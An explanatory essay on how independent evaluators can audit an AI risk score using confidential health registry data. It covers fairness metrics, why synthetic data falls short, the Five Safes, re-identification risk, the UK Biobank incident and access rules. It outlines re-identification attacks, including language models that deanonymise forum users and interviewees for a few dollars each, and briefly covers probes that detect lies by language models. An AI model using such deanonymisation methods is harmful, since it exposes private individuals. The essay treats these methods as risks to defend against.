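# Giving independent evaluators access to sensitive data without creating new risks

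## Why evaluators need sensitive data, and what stands in the way

An external audit of an AI model is done by an evaluator, a person or body independent of the company or institution that owns the model. Evaluators can answer some questions with exam papers or made-up prompts. Others are about how a model treats particular people, such as whether a welfare agency's fraud score flags one nationality too often, or whether a hospital's risk score overlooks older people. To answer these, evaluators have to compare the model's output with what happened to real people. Hospitals, tax offices and statistical agencies hold those records and have promised to keep them confidential. Since the early 2000s, many of these bodies have let outside researchers analyse confidential records under supervision without taking them away, and audits can use the same methods.

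### An invented audit

Later sections return to the following invented case. A health authority has bought a model that estimates every adult's probability of emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months, and family doctors call in the patients with the highest scores. The authority asks an evaluator to find out whether the model works equally well across districts, ages and ethnic groups. The evidence is in a regional health registry of 1,000,000 adults. (A registry is a continuously maintained collection of records on a whole population or patient group, with rules for who may use it.) However, the evaluator cannot get a copy of the records from the registry or of the model from its vendor, because both refuse to hand them over.

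The registry, as the data holder, wants to protect the people in its files and keep their trust. It has reason to worry about giving out copies of its data. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Trusted Research Environments (TRE) Green Paper* (2021) points out that a custodian that distributes records loses direct control over who uses them, for what research, and what those users publish.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what the vendor, who owns the model, may want to keep secret: the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its architecture, its training methods and its training data. The vendor may also prefer to be vague about which version is being tested, because that would let it submit one version and sell another.

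Evaluators also need to keep their test cases secret from the model's owner. An owner who sees them can train the model on them, and a good result is then weak evidence that the model will do well on other cases.

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner; $P_E$ and $R_M$ are defined the same way with the roles exchanged. There is a privacy problem if $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, and a mutual privacy problem if $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty either. The definition covers two parties, but the invented audit has three, and the third adds more than another secret to protect. To score a person in the registry, somebody has to run the model on that person's record, so either the vendor sends the model to the registry or the registry sends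 the records to the vendor. Both options expose one party's secrets to somebody other than the evaluator.

In real cases, too, evaluators are usually refused access. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) collects several examples. The Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, its algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. The UK government dropped a biased algorithm from its immigration services in 2020, after a judicial review, and never released further information about it. When the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net audited the family allowance fund's fraud model in 2023, it had no labelled records and could not query the model, so it built a replica and tested it on simulated types of claimant.

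### What the evaluator has to measure

Scotland has a real counterpart to the invented model, a score called SPARRA that estimates each person's risk of emergency admission within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for around 80% of the population. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) checked the score on about 4.3 million people, by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and place of residence.

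The researchers measured "equally well" in more than one way and got different results. One measure is calibration, which means that among people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have an emergency admission or die within the year. The score was well calibrated in nearly every group. Another measure is the false omission rate, the share of people below a chosen cutoff who were admitted or died anyway. That rate differed substantially between every pair of groups compared, wherever the researchers set the cutoff, and was higher in towns than in the countryside.

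A score can be accurate in every group and still miss more people in some. Suppose that doctors call in everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. In one district, everyone below the line has a risk of 2%, and in another, everyone below it has a risk of 8%. The predictions are correct in both districts, but the second has four times as many missed admissions per person below the line. Thoma and colleagues do not regard such differences as a fault in the score, and they argue against adjusting it to remove them, because that would make it worse at predicting admissions overall. Others may disagree, but an evaluator who wants to inform the debate has to measure both the accuracy of the predictions and the rate of missed admissions in each group. Both measurements require knowing which individuals were admitted.

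The study also needed more personal data than the score does. Ethnicity is not among SPARRA's inputs, so Public Health Scotland had to find it by cross-referencing other datasets, including the COVID-19 vaccination programme. Only the holder of the records could have linked them this way. Even then, 11.5% of people had no recorded ethnicity, and they were older on average than the rest. Some ethnic groups were so small that the researchers merged everybody into "white" and "non-white". In one respect the Scottish researchers had an easier time than the hypothetical evaluator will, because Public Health Scotland both calculates the score and holds the data, so no vendor could block their access.

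### Why substitutes do not work

The obvious alternative to the registry is hospital data that researchers can already use. Two American collections, MIMIC-IV and eICU, dominate. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) reports that MIMIC-IV holds 546,028 admissions of more than 265,000 patients, and that eICU holds 200,859 unit stays at 208 hospitals. Models can look very fair on such data. The model in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) passed its equity thresholds in all 16 subgroups of MIMIC-IV. But MIMIC-IV comes from a single academic centre in Boston, and its race and ethnicity entries have gaps and inconsistencies, so this result doesn't show whether the model would be fair in a rural district on another continent.

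A more basic problem is that hospital datasets include only people who reached a hospital. The vendor's model is supposed to predict who in the whole adult population will reach one, so an evaluator cannot test it without records of people who did not. The vendor may also have trained the model on the public files, in which case it could score well on them by recall alone.

Synthetic records are the other popular substitute. A program learns the statistical patterns in the real records and generates artificial people with similar patterns. Zaccour and colleagues tested whether an audit still works when synthetic records replace real ones. They trained models on two public datasets, one of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and one of 221,702 New York residents in a census survey. They measured the gaps between racial groups on real records they had held back, then repeated the measurement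 on synthetic records from four generators.

Audits using synthetic records from PrivBayes, a generator designed to protect privacy, suggested parity between the groups whatever the truth was. The other three generators preserved some of the difference between a mildly and a severely unequal model, but audits on their output still understated the inequality. For the severely unequal models, fewer than 1% of the estimates from synthetic records fell within the range that the real records gave, and for the mildly unequal ones, at most 8% did. A better generator may well be developed, but the evaluator would still need the real records to check whether it had preserved the gap in question.

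Whether the registry could hand over a reduced file instead depends on what is missing. In the parole data, the model slightly disadvantaged Black people, but in more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 records and a quarter of samples of 500, the wrong group appeared to be the disadvantaged one. Leaving out a single important input could also mislead the evaluator, as could missing values. When 1% of the values in the five most important inputs were missing for the disadvantaged group alone, only 72% of estimates stayed within the range obtained from complete data.

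Even a registry of a million adults can contain few cases for a small group in a single district. If the registry spans 25 districts of equal size, an ethnic group that makes up 2% of the population has about 800 adults in each. If one in twenty of them has an emergency admission in a year, the evaluator has about 40 admissions per district, before splitting by age.

Zaccour and colleagues did find one reduced form of access that works for a first look. If the data holder releases only a table of the model's right and wrong predictions for each group, with random noise added to protect individuals, an evaluator can usually compute the gaps between groups accurately. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables, apparently without the noise, when it investigated the tax administration's childcare-allowance algorithm in 2021, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect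 discrimination in legal proceedings. But an evaluator cannot use a table to look for the cause of a gap or to examine a group that wasn't listed beforehand.

### Data, computing power or access to the model

Evaluators also negotiate with the model owner, and the debate has mostly been about how far they may look inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked what else evaluators could negotiate for. The question is relevant to current disputes over embedded evaluators, who are outsiders that an AI company lets work within its own systems.

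In their simulated audits, the researchers use a small neural network, called the probe, in place of the evaluator. They train it to reach a verdict from the information the evaluator would have, and they vary access, data and compute together. Access ranges from the model's answer alone, to its raw score, to the activity of its inner layers. Data is the number of queries or transcripts, and compute is the size of the probe.

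| Audit task | Models under audit | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute |
| Detect whether the owner reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access, nearly all of it from the inner layer closest to the output |

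The fairness task is the one closest to the invented audit. Each of the 1,650 classifiers took five inputs, one of them a yes-or-no group label $a$, and learned from 5,000 artificial records. To get a wide spread of gaps, the researchers added a term to the training objective that penalised the gap in some classifiers and rewarded it in others. From between 4 and 100 queries, the probe then had to estimate

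$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=0]\,\big|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for input $x$. Enlarging the probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. Adding queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the probe was fairly large. Opening the inner layers gained only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues offer a simple explanation: the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the evaluator is looking for.

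To detect manipulation, the probe had to tell honest responses from substituted ones. With only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, however much data and compute it had. Each of three further disclosures helped: the raw score, the last inner layer and the first inner layer. In lie detection, 100 transcripts with one inner layer visible were slightly more useful than 3,000 transcripts with none. But the lie detectors did not generalise well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best-equipped ones averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds.

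The invented audit contains both sorts of problem. Comparing districts is a fairness task. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers and sends back the scores, the evaluator also has to know that the scores came from the model the doctors use, and it can't tell that from the outputs alone.

The fairness result is weaker support for access to real records than it first appears. "Data" in this experiment meant queries, and the researchers could generate as many artificial ones as they liked. An evaluator can also compute the gap $\Delta$ without knowing whether anybody was admitted to hospital, whereas calibration and the false omission rate require that outcome. The probe learned from 1,155 other classifiers whose true gaps the researchers knew, and nobody auditing a single vendor's product will have those. The same pattern has not been shown to hold for a large model built on years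 of hospital and prescription records, and Goyal and colleagues say that their curves do not represent every audit. The case for giving evaluators access to real records rests more on the Scottish study and on the failures of synthetic data.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Suppose the registry agrees in principle. It can pseudonymise the data by replacing names, addresses and patient numbers with codes, but each row still describes one person, with an age, a district and a medical history. Jefferson and Smith (2026) warn in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* that people can still be recognised from such records, especially in combination with other data.

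Anonymous data has to meet a higher standard. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), information is anonymous if it does not relate to an individual, or if the individual is neither identified nor identifiable. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* lists practical tests from the draft, including that nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in a different dataset, and that nobody can draw an inference that is both specific and meaningful.

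Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft also makes anonymity relative, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The registry keeps the key to its codes, so for the registry the coded file remains personal data. An evaluator who has no key and cannot copy the file might argue that it is anonymous in their hands. It would be rash to plan an audit around that argument yet, because the guidelines were still a draft when consultation closed on 30 October 2026 and EU legislators are revising the law on which they are based. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed that month to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, but the final text still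 had to be negotiated.

### The Five Safes

If the file cannot be made harmless without ruining it for the audit, the protection has to come from somewhere else. Data holders commonly plan that protection with the Five Safes, a checklist that grew out of a 2003 proposal at the UK Office for National Statistics. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, phrase each item as a question. For the invented audit the questions become:

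- Safe projects: is checking the vendor's model a lawful, ethical and worthwhile use of these records?
- Safe people: can the registry trust the evaluator to handle them properly, and does the evaluator need training?
- Safe settings: how well does the place where the work happens prevent unauthorised use and mistakes?
- Safe data: do the records have enough detail for the audit, and no more than it needs?
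- Safe outputs: could the published results give away something about an individual?

Green and Ritchie insist that the five "safes" are scales that a data holder sets jointly, though the word "safe" misleads people into treating them as tests to pass. A file that anybody can download needs very heavy anonymisation, because nothing else protects it. In a secure facility with trained users and a manual check on every result, the data holder may need to remove little more than names and other direct identifiers. The secure facility suits evaluators better because the data keep the small groups and fine detail that an audit depends on. This is usually a trusted research environment (TRE), a closed computing environment where approved people analyse records that they cannot take away. Jefferson and Smith count around 100 secure environments for health data in the UK.

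Green and Ritchie confine their discussion to research uses such as statistical analysis and set AI modelling aside because it presents different challenges. But an audit brings a model into contact with the records, so the registry has two dangers to consider. The older one is re-identification, working out which person a pseudonymised record belongs to. The other is memorisation, in which a model stores particular training records so that somebody can later recover or recognise them from it. Memorisation becomes a danger if the vendor wants to retrain its model on the registry's records and take the retrained model away.

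## Estimating how easily people could be re-identified

Re-identification usually works by linkage. Somebody who knows a few facts about a person looks for records that match, and if only one does, everything else in it is exposed. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known case, which involved a 1990s insurance claims database on 135,000 Massachusetts patients. It listed dates of birth, sex and postcodes but no names. The researcher Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20, compared those three items with the claims data, and found the record of the state's governor, William Weld.

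The registry in the invented audit likewise has to consider what somebody could do with the evaluator's file. Even if the evaluator is honest, the file could leak, or a team member might recognise a neighbour by accident. Before deciding how much detail to release, the registry needs to estimate how many people someone could single out using a few known facts.

### Counting people who look alike

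A person is unique if nobody else in the population has the same combination of known facts. A file is k-anonymous if at least k records share each combination of those facts that appears in it, so an attacker who knows only those facts is left with at least k candidates. If all the candidates have the same disease, the attacker still learns that the person has it.

Suppose that N people fall evenly into K combinations. Any other person has a 1 in K chance of sharing yours, so the chance that none of the other N − 1 people does is

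$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{N-1} \approx e^{-N/K}.$$

The registry has 1,000,000 adults. Say an attacker knows someone's birth year (80 possibilities), sex (2) and local area (300, or twelve in each of the 25 districts). That gives 48,000 combinations with about 21 people in each, so almost nobody is unique. If the attacker also knows which of 200 diagnosis groups the person belongs to, there are 9.6 million combinations and about 90% of people are unique, even if none of the four facts is unusual on its own.

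Real people do not spread evenly. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, use a more general formula, in which a person with the combination $x$ is unique in a population of $n$ with probability

$$\xi_x = (1-p(x))^{n-1},$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person has that combination. People with common combinations are hidden in a crowd, and people with rare ones stand out.

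This can raise or lower the total. If half of the registry's adults have no recorded diagnosis and so share a single group, almost none of them are unique, and the overall share falls from 90% to about 47%. If ethnicity replaces the diagnoses instead, an ethnic group that makes up 2% of the population has 20,000 adults spread over the 48,000 combinations of birth year, sex and area. About 66% of them are unique, while almost nobody in the majority is. An average for the whole registry would hide this difference, even though the audit is supposed to examine small groups.

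### Evidence from real and simulated attacks

Data holders often release only a sample of their records and argue that this gives people deniability, because a matching record might belong to someone similar who was left out. To test that argument, Rocher and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated, then used it to estimate how rare a full combination of values would be. They tried the model on 210 populations built from census and survey data, the largest with nearly nine million people, where they could count the people who were actually unique.

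The model worked well even when trained on only 1% of the records. In the American census data, when it gave someone a more than 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time. An attacker could therefore often tell whether a match was right. Rocher and colleagues also reexamined Governor Weld's case and estimated that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the medical file had also recorded that Weld had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

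The most quoted figure from "Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. This measures how distinctive people are, but it is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed. An attacker would have to know all 15 attributes, and the file would have to record them correctly.

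In August 2016, Australia's health department published up to thirty years of medical and pharmaceutical bills for 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people. It had encrypted the patient numbers, removed some rare events and shifted every date at random by up to two weeks. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes how Teague first searched the file for herself. It contained 17,310 women born in her year, but only 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. None of those records matched her children's exact birthdays, allowing for the shifted dates. She wasn't in the sample, but she would have been easy to find if she had been.

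The researchers then collected facts about well-known Australians from Wikipedia and news stories, such as childbirths, sports injuries and operations. Seven of the 43 searches matched exactly one record. The researchers compared these matches with national statistics where they could and concluded that three or four of the seven were probably right. Another match turned out to be the wrong man, though it had looked convincing because it rested on a test for tuberculosis, which is rare in Australia.

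Shifting the dates further would not have solved the problem. More than 55,000 mothers in the file had a unique combination of their own birth year and the dates they gave birth. Shifts of up to 28 days would still have left 30,000 of them unique, and shifts of up to 90 days would have left more than 9,000. Shifts of 90 days would also have made the dates too inaccurate for many studies of pregnancy.

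Even payment totals can identify people. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total of government payments for medical services that was unique in the file. A health insurer that knew its customers' totals could find their records in bulk, and Culnane and colleagues warn that this might never be reported. They call k-anonymity inherently flawed because it is so hard to predict which combinations of facts will identify someone. Australia's privacy commissioner nevertheless reported that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable". Culnane and colleagues dispute this finding in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019).

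El Emam and colleagues are more sceptical of such demonstrations. They searched the literature up to October 2010 for attacks that had actually identified people, and found 14, six of them on health data. The attackers identified 26% of records on average, and 34% in the health datasets. But many of the attacks were small, and the confidence interval for health data ran from 0 to 74%. In 12 of the 14 cases, the data had not been prepared to a recognised standard. Only one of the health datasets met such a standard, and attackers correctly identified 2 people out of 15,000 in it, or 0.013%.

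The review has weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. Its averages could be too high because failed attacks are less likely to be published, or too low because people who succeed with bad intentions will keep quiet. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four authors did consulting work on de-identification.

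The Australian and American results are compatible because the files were so different. The Australian file listed dated events over decades, while the American one followed the Safe Harbor standard, which reduces dates to the year, removes areas with 20,000 people or fewer, and groups everyone aged 90 or over together. An evaluator of a hospital-admission score would find such a file hard to use.

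*De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes how a team prepared the insurance claims of 113,000 patients for public release by merging categories and cutting some claims from the histories of 9,556 people. In one simulated attack on the modified data, the team could correctly identify 0.84% of patients, or about 950 people.

### What language models change

These attacks mostly matched structured data such as dates, codes and amounts. Free text used to be safer in practice because somebody had to read it and search for the person by hand, but language models can now do both.

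*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the results. They turned each user's posts into a profile, removed names, links and handles, and gave it to a language model that could search the web. The model identified 226 of the users, or 67%. When it named somebody, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

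In a second experiment, they matched forum accounts against a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles and compared language models with an older technique once used on anonymous film ratings. With both methods tuned so that 99% of matches were correct, the language models found 45.1% of the users and the older technique found 0.1%. The researchers caution that people who link to their LinkedIn page are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

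Interviews are a harder test. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li tried to identify 24 of the scientists and succeeded with six. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 and judged that they had correctly identified nine, although they couldn't fully verify the matches.

To get around that problem, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Of the 15 language model configurations tested, the best five each identified 47 to 48% of the people. Even after names and similar details were masked, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of a sample of transcripts that the models had identified before. The rate was much lower for ordinary people. In 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic, Wen and Li could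 verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

None of these studies used medical records, and most people's illnesses are not on the web, so the studies are weak evidence that a table of coded diagnoses has become easier to link to named people. They do show that removing names from text is poor protection, and that an attacker with a leaked file can now try to identify many people, at a few dollars each, instead of only a few chosen targets.

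Cutting off internet access reduces the risk of re-identification but doesn't eliminate it. Three of the models in Wen and Li's study identified 15 to 28% of the interviews without searching, using only what they had learned in training. Somebody who installed a language model inside a closed computing environment might therefore still recognise people with a public profile. For people without one, separation from outside data is a strong defence. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reports that the academic literature describes no further methods of re-identification when the data holder carefully prevents linking and admits only legitimate researchers and analysts.

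### The dispute over UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers, and more than 20,000 researchers have had approval to use it. The annex to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) lists its de-identification steps. UK Biobank's board commissioned the report after somebody offered participants' data for sale in China.

UK Biobank never gives researchers names, addresses, exact dates of birth or NHS numbers. It also withholds rare occupations, unedited free text and the name of the hospital that admitted a participant, and by default it blurs the faces in brain scans. It gives out home locations only on request, as a 1 km grid square or a small census area, and uses a 10 km square in sparsely populated places. No project gets both the square and the census area, because someone living near a boundary might be one of very few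 people in the overlap.

If a researcher needs finer detail, UK Biobank may work out the answer itself and release only that, such as whether a participant had a managerial job. Otherwise, it can supply the detail in a separate project that the researcher cannot link to the main dataset. The researcher might use precise locations there to calculate pollution exposure. UK Biobank then groups the results so that no row is unique before adding them to the main dataset.

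Genetic sequences are unique to a person no matter how UK Biobank groups them. UK Biobank considers the practical risk of re-identification small because an attacker would need another copy of the sequence with a name attached. Photographs do not seem to be a good substitute for that copy. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* found that matching genomes to faces had a low average success rate.

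In March 2026 the Guardian showed that a person could still be re-identified after these steps. Some researchers had accidentally published UK Biobank participants' data along with their computer code. The data included hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter used them to find her hospital diagnoses.

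The invented registry of a million adults shows why so few details were needed. About 1,000 of them would share a given month and year of birth. If one in a hundred of those had a major operation in a given year, there would be ten candidates, and a rough date for the operation would usually be enough to pick one out. Most of UK Biobank's rules deal with one sensitive field at a time, but here the combination of fields identified her.

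UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, disagreed that anything had gone wrong with its approach. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, he told participants that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". He argued that the volunteer had chosen to share the facts, and that an attacker would always need specific, matching information from another source. Lord Tarassenko, a participant who had also led a study using the data, similarly told the House of Lords that the probability of re-identification was very low but not zero (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026).

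In *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley reply that the two facts were easy to know. They also point out that the UK regulator treats data as personal if someone could re-identify the people in it using public sources and ordinary investigative techniques.

Rocher and Morley have the stronger argument. The volunteer's consent made the demonstration ethical, but a colleague or former partner could know the same two facts without that consent. The 14 years without a known case are some evidence that few people try to re-identify participants, or at least that few publicise it, but poor evidence of how many attempts would succeed, because anyone who identified a participant for private purposes would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

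The oversight committee was more cautious than Collins. It repeated that, as far as UK Biobank knows, nobody has identified a participant without that person's cooperation. But it found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on the risk, and recommended commissioning a new study that takes the latest AI models into account. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre wants that study repeated regularly as models improve.

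### What the evaluator can do without

Data minimisation means taking only the details that a project needs. The evaluator in the invented audit can work with much less detail than the vendor's model uses. The registry can run the model on the full records and attach the scores to a coarser file, which the evaluator can use to measure errors. Coarsening the model's own inputs would be a mistake, because the scores would no longer be the ones that doctors see.

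The even-spread formula gives a rough idea of what each change would achieve.

| Change to the file | Combinations | Share of people unique | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: birth year, sex, 300 areas, 200 diagnosis groups | 9,600,000 | 90% | None |
| Five-year age bands | 1,920,000 | 59% | Blurs differences between nearby ages |
| 20 broad diagnosis groups | 960,000 | 35% | Makes it harder to trace a gap to particular illnesses |
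| 25 districts instead of 300 areas | 800,000 | 29% | Hides badly served neighbourhoods within a district |
| Both age bands and districts | 160,000 | 0.2% | Both of those costs |

Even 0.2% is about 1,900 people, and an uneven population would probably have more.

Small areas are the easiest detail to give up, because the health authority asked about districts. The evaluator might still want to compare towns with the countryside, since the Scottish researchers found different rates of missed admissions in the two. The registry can add a flag marking each record as urban or rural without revealing the small area.

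Exact dates are riskier than they look. If one in twenty adults has an emergency admission in a year, that is 50,000 people, and about 42% of them would be unique on birth year, sex and day of admission alone. The main comparison needs only a yes-or-no flag showing whether each person had an admission within twelve months of the score. Without dates, however, the evaluator cannot check whether the model does worse in winter, or whether its inputs came from before the admission it was supposed to predict. The registry would have to make those checks itself.

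Shifting the dates would be a worse compromise. A random shift of up to two weeks either way would move about 2% of the year's admissions out of the twelve-month window and a similar number into it. The evaluator would then have wrong outcomes for some people, and the Australian results suggest that the privacy gain would be small.

The evaluator can usually do without free text too, provided the registry has coded the admissions reliably. Doctors' notes might show why the model missed a patient, for example that the relative who looked after them had just died. If the evaluator needs these reasons, registry staff could read a small sample of notes and record them under agreed headings. This takes staff time, and the evaluator has to trust the staff's interpretation of the notes.

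The model's risk score could also identify someone if it is as precise as 13.8472%, just as the Australian payment totals could, at least to a vendor or doctor who has a list of names and scores. Rounding scores to the nearest percentage point would barely affect a calibration check. But it could put people on the wrong side of the cutoff for a call from their doctor, so the registry should also state which side each person's original score was on.

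The evaluator needs ethnicity because the audit is partly about it, but coarsening the other columns reduces the risk of including it. With five-year age bands and 25 districts, the 2% ethnic group has about 25 people in each combination, and hardly anyone is unique. Adding the 200 diagnosis groups makes about 88% of that ethnic group unique again. It would make sense to leave diagnoses out of the first file and have the evaluator request them only if it finds a gap that needs explaining.

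The registry should measure the remaining risk on the actual file before releasing it, because the formula assumes the population is evenly distributed, and no population is. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes one method. The data holder generates an artificial population that resembles the file, draws a sample from it, and calculates how often an attacker would be right when matching a sampled record to a person in that population. For this audit, the registry would need to repeat the calculation for each small ethnic group, because most of a small group could be exposed even if the average risk is low.

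## Admitting an evaluator to a trusted research environment

Once the registry decides how much detail the evaluator's file should contain, it has to let the evaluator in. Trusted research environments admit outsiders through a fixed procedure that starts with an application and ends with the deletion of the data. Data holders wrote their rules for public-interest research, and audits don't always fit them. An audit usually has a client, the model's owner may lose business because of it, and someone else's software has to run on the machines that hold the records.

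The rules also differ from place to place. Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, lets approved institutions analyse pseudonymised records on its "researcher machines". Finland has a separate permit authority for health and social data, Findata. According to Kela's *Data Request Service*, a guide from the Finnish social insurance institution, Findata decides on applications that combine records from several data holders, or that use data from private providers or the national Kanta services.

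In the UK, the NHS is still connecting its data. In *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), which the government set up in 2025, announced eleven projects it is backing. One is to prepare for a national network of secure data environments for children's care. Researchers will still need approval for each use and will work inside secure environments.

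The European Union's Regulation 2025/327 creates the European Health Data Space, under which every member state will have at least one permit authority, called a health data access body. Member states must name these bodies by 26 March 2027, and the European Commission must set the technical requirements for the secure environments by the same date. The rules on reusing health data apply from 26 March 2029. Some categories follow in 2031, including genetic data and data on social and economic influences on health, so an evaluator who wants to compare rich and poor patients may have to wait longer. Until 2029, evaluators have to apply under national rules. Finland is probably the best preview of the European system, since its permit authority, Findata, led the drafting of the EU's proposed guideline on access procedures, *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on the procedures and formats*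 (Juuti, Boubaki and colleagues, 2025).

### Purpose and legal basis

The evaluator first has to show that the rules permit the audit. The European Union's regulation is unusually explicit: Article 53 includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems, among the permitted uses of health data. But it lists this as an example of scientific research, so the audit must also qualify as health research. That means it must contribute to public health or the assessment of health technology, or help keep care safe and of high quality. The hypothetical audit of a hospital-admission score should qualify. A test of whether an insurer's pricing model treats people with diabetes fairly might well not, even if health records were the only good evidence.

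The health authority could instead apply for the permit itself and list the evaluator's staff as the people with access. Public bodies can use the data to check the quality and safety of care, or for their regulatory work, and can have a third party process the data on their behalf. If the authority has a legal mandate in public health, it also gets a decision within two months instead of three.

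That month may not be worth saving. The authority chose the model, and a bad result would embarrass it. As the permit holder, it would also decide whether to request more data when the evaluator finds a gap that needs explaining. An evaluator that applies in its own name can make that decision itself.

Each applicant must state a lawful ground for using personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The health authority would normally rely on its public task. A private evaluator without a public commission must justify a different ground and show relevant expertise, such as professional qualifications in health care or research. A software-testing firm might need to add a health researcher to its team.

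The regulation also bans using the data for advertising or marketing. The ban could apply to a vendor who commissions an audit mainly to quote the result in sales brochures, though no access body has yet had to rule on such a case. Publishing a result and letting the vendor cite it later is probably acceptable, but the application should not give sales as the purpose.

Statistics Denmark's *Prices and price agreements* describes the researcher scheme as open to scientific and statistical surveys. A regulator may do better under a separate scheme for public authorities, which Statistics Denmark presented at the ISI World Statistics Congress. An authority gets full registers for twelve months at a time, without describing a project, as long as the data are relevant to its own field. This helps in an audit because the authority can follow up an unexpected result without asking permission again.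 Price is one hurdle, according to the presentation.

Operators of British trusted research environments expect a project to have potential public benefit. The UK Health Data Research Alliance cites research showing that people generally accept the use of anonymised medical records if it could benefit the public, but are more likely to be uncomfortable when companies get access. An evaluator paid by the vendor should therefore expect harder questions than one paid by the health authority, even if both plan the same tests.

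### Vetting and conflicts of interest

Denmark vets the institution first. Statistics Denmark's *Authorisation of research institutions*, whose rules date from around 2022, limits authorisation to permanent research or analysis groups located in Denmark. The group needs a manager who takes responsibility for compliance and at least three people with experience of large datasets of this kind. A private group must have existed for at least a year. The Director General approves each authorisation, and the institution then signs a data processing agreement.

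A team that an authority assembles for a single audit would fail these tests. So would most foreign AI evaluators, who would probably have to work through an authorised Danish institution. Denmark had 541 such institutions at the end of 2025, according to Statistics Denmark's *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2025* (2026), so a partner should not be hard to find. Private consultants normally cannot use records about companies, though the Director General can make an exception for research done for a public authority or a non-governmental organisation. The restriction wouldn't affect an audit that uses patient records, but it could block an audit of a tax authority's model for selecting firms to inspect.

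Each person then needs approval. At Statistics Denmark, new users accept a user agreement and pass a ten-question quiz on data security, according to Steno Diabetes Center Aarhus' staff guide, *Onboarding to Statistics Denmark*. The UK Health Data Research Alliance also recommends training, and terms of use that forbid users to re-identify anyone or share a login. Users should also report any security weakness immediately and not exploit it. This rule is especially relevant to AI evaluators, many of whom look for weaknesses in systems as part of their job, because permission to attack the model does not extend to the environment around it.

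None of this vetting deals properly with conflicts of interest. The European Union's regulation requires access bodies to avoid conflicts among their own staff and functions, but it does not require applicants to say who is paying for the work. That may matter little for an academic study, but it is one of the first things a reader of an audit would want to know. The registry can and should still ask whether the evaluator's fee depends on the result, whether the evaluator has worked for the vendor or a competitor, and who can stop publication.

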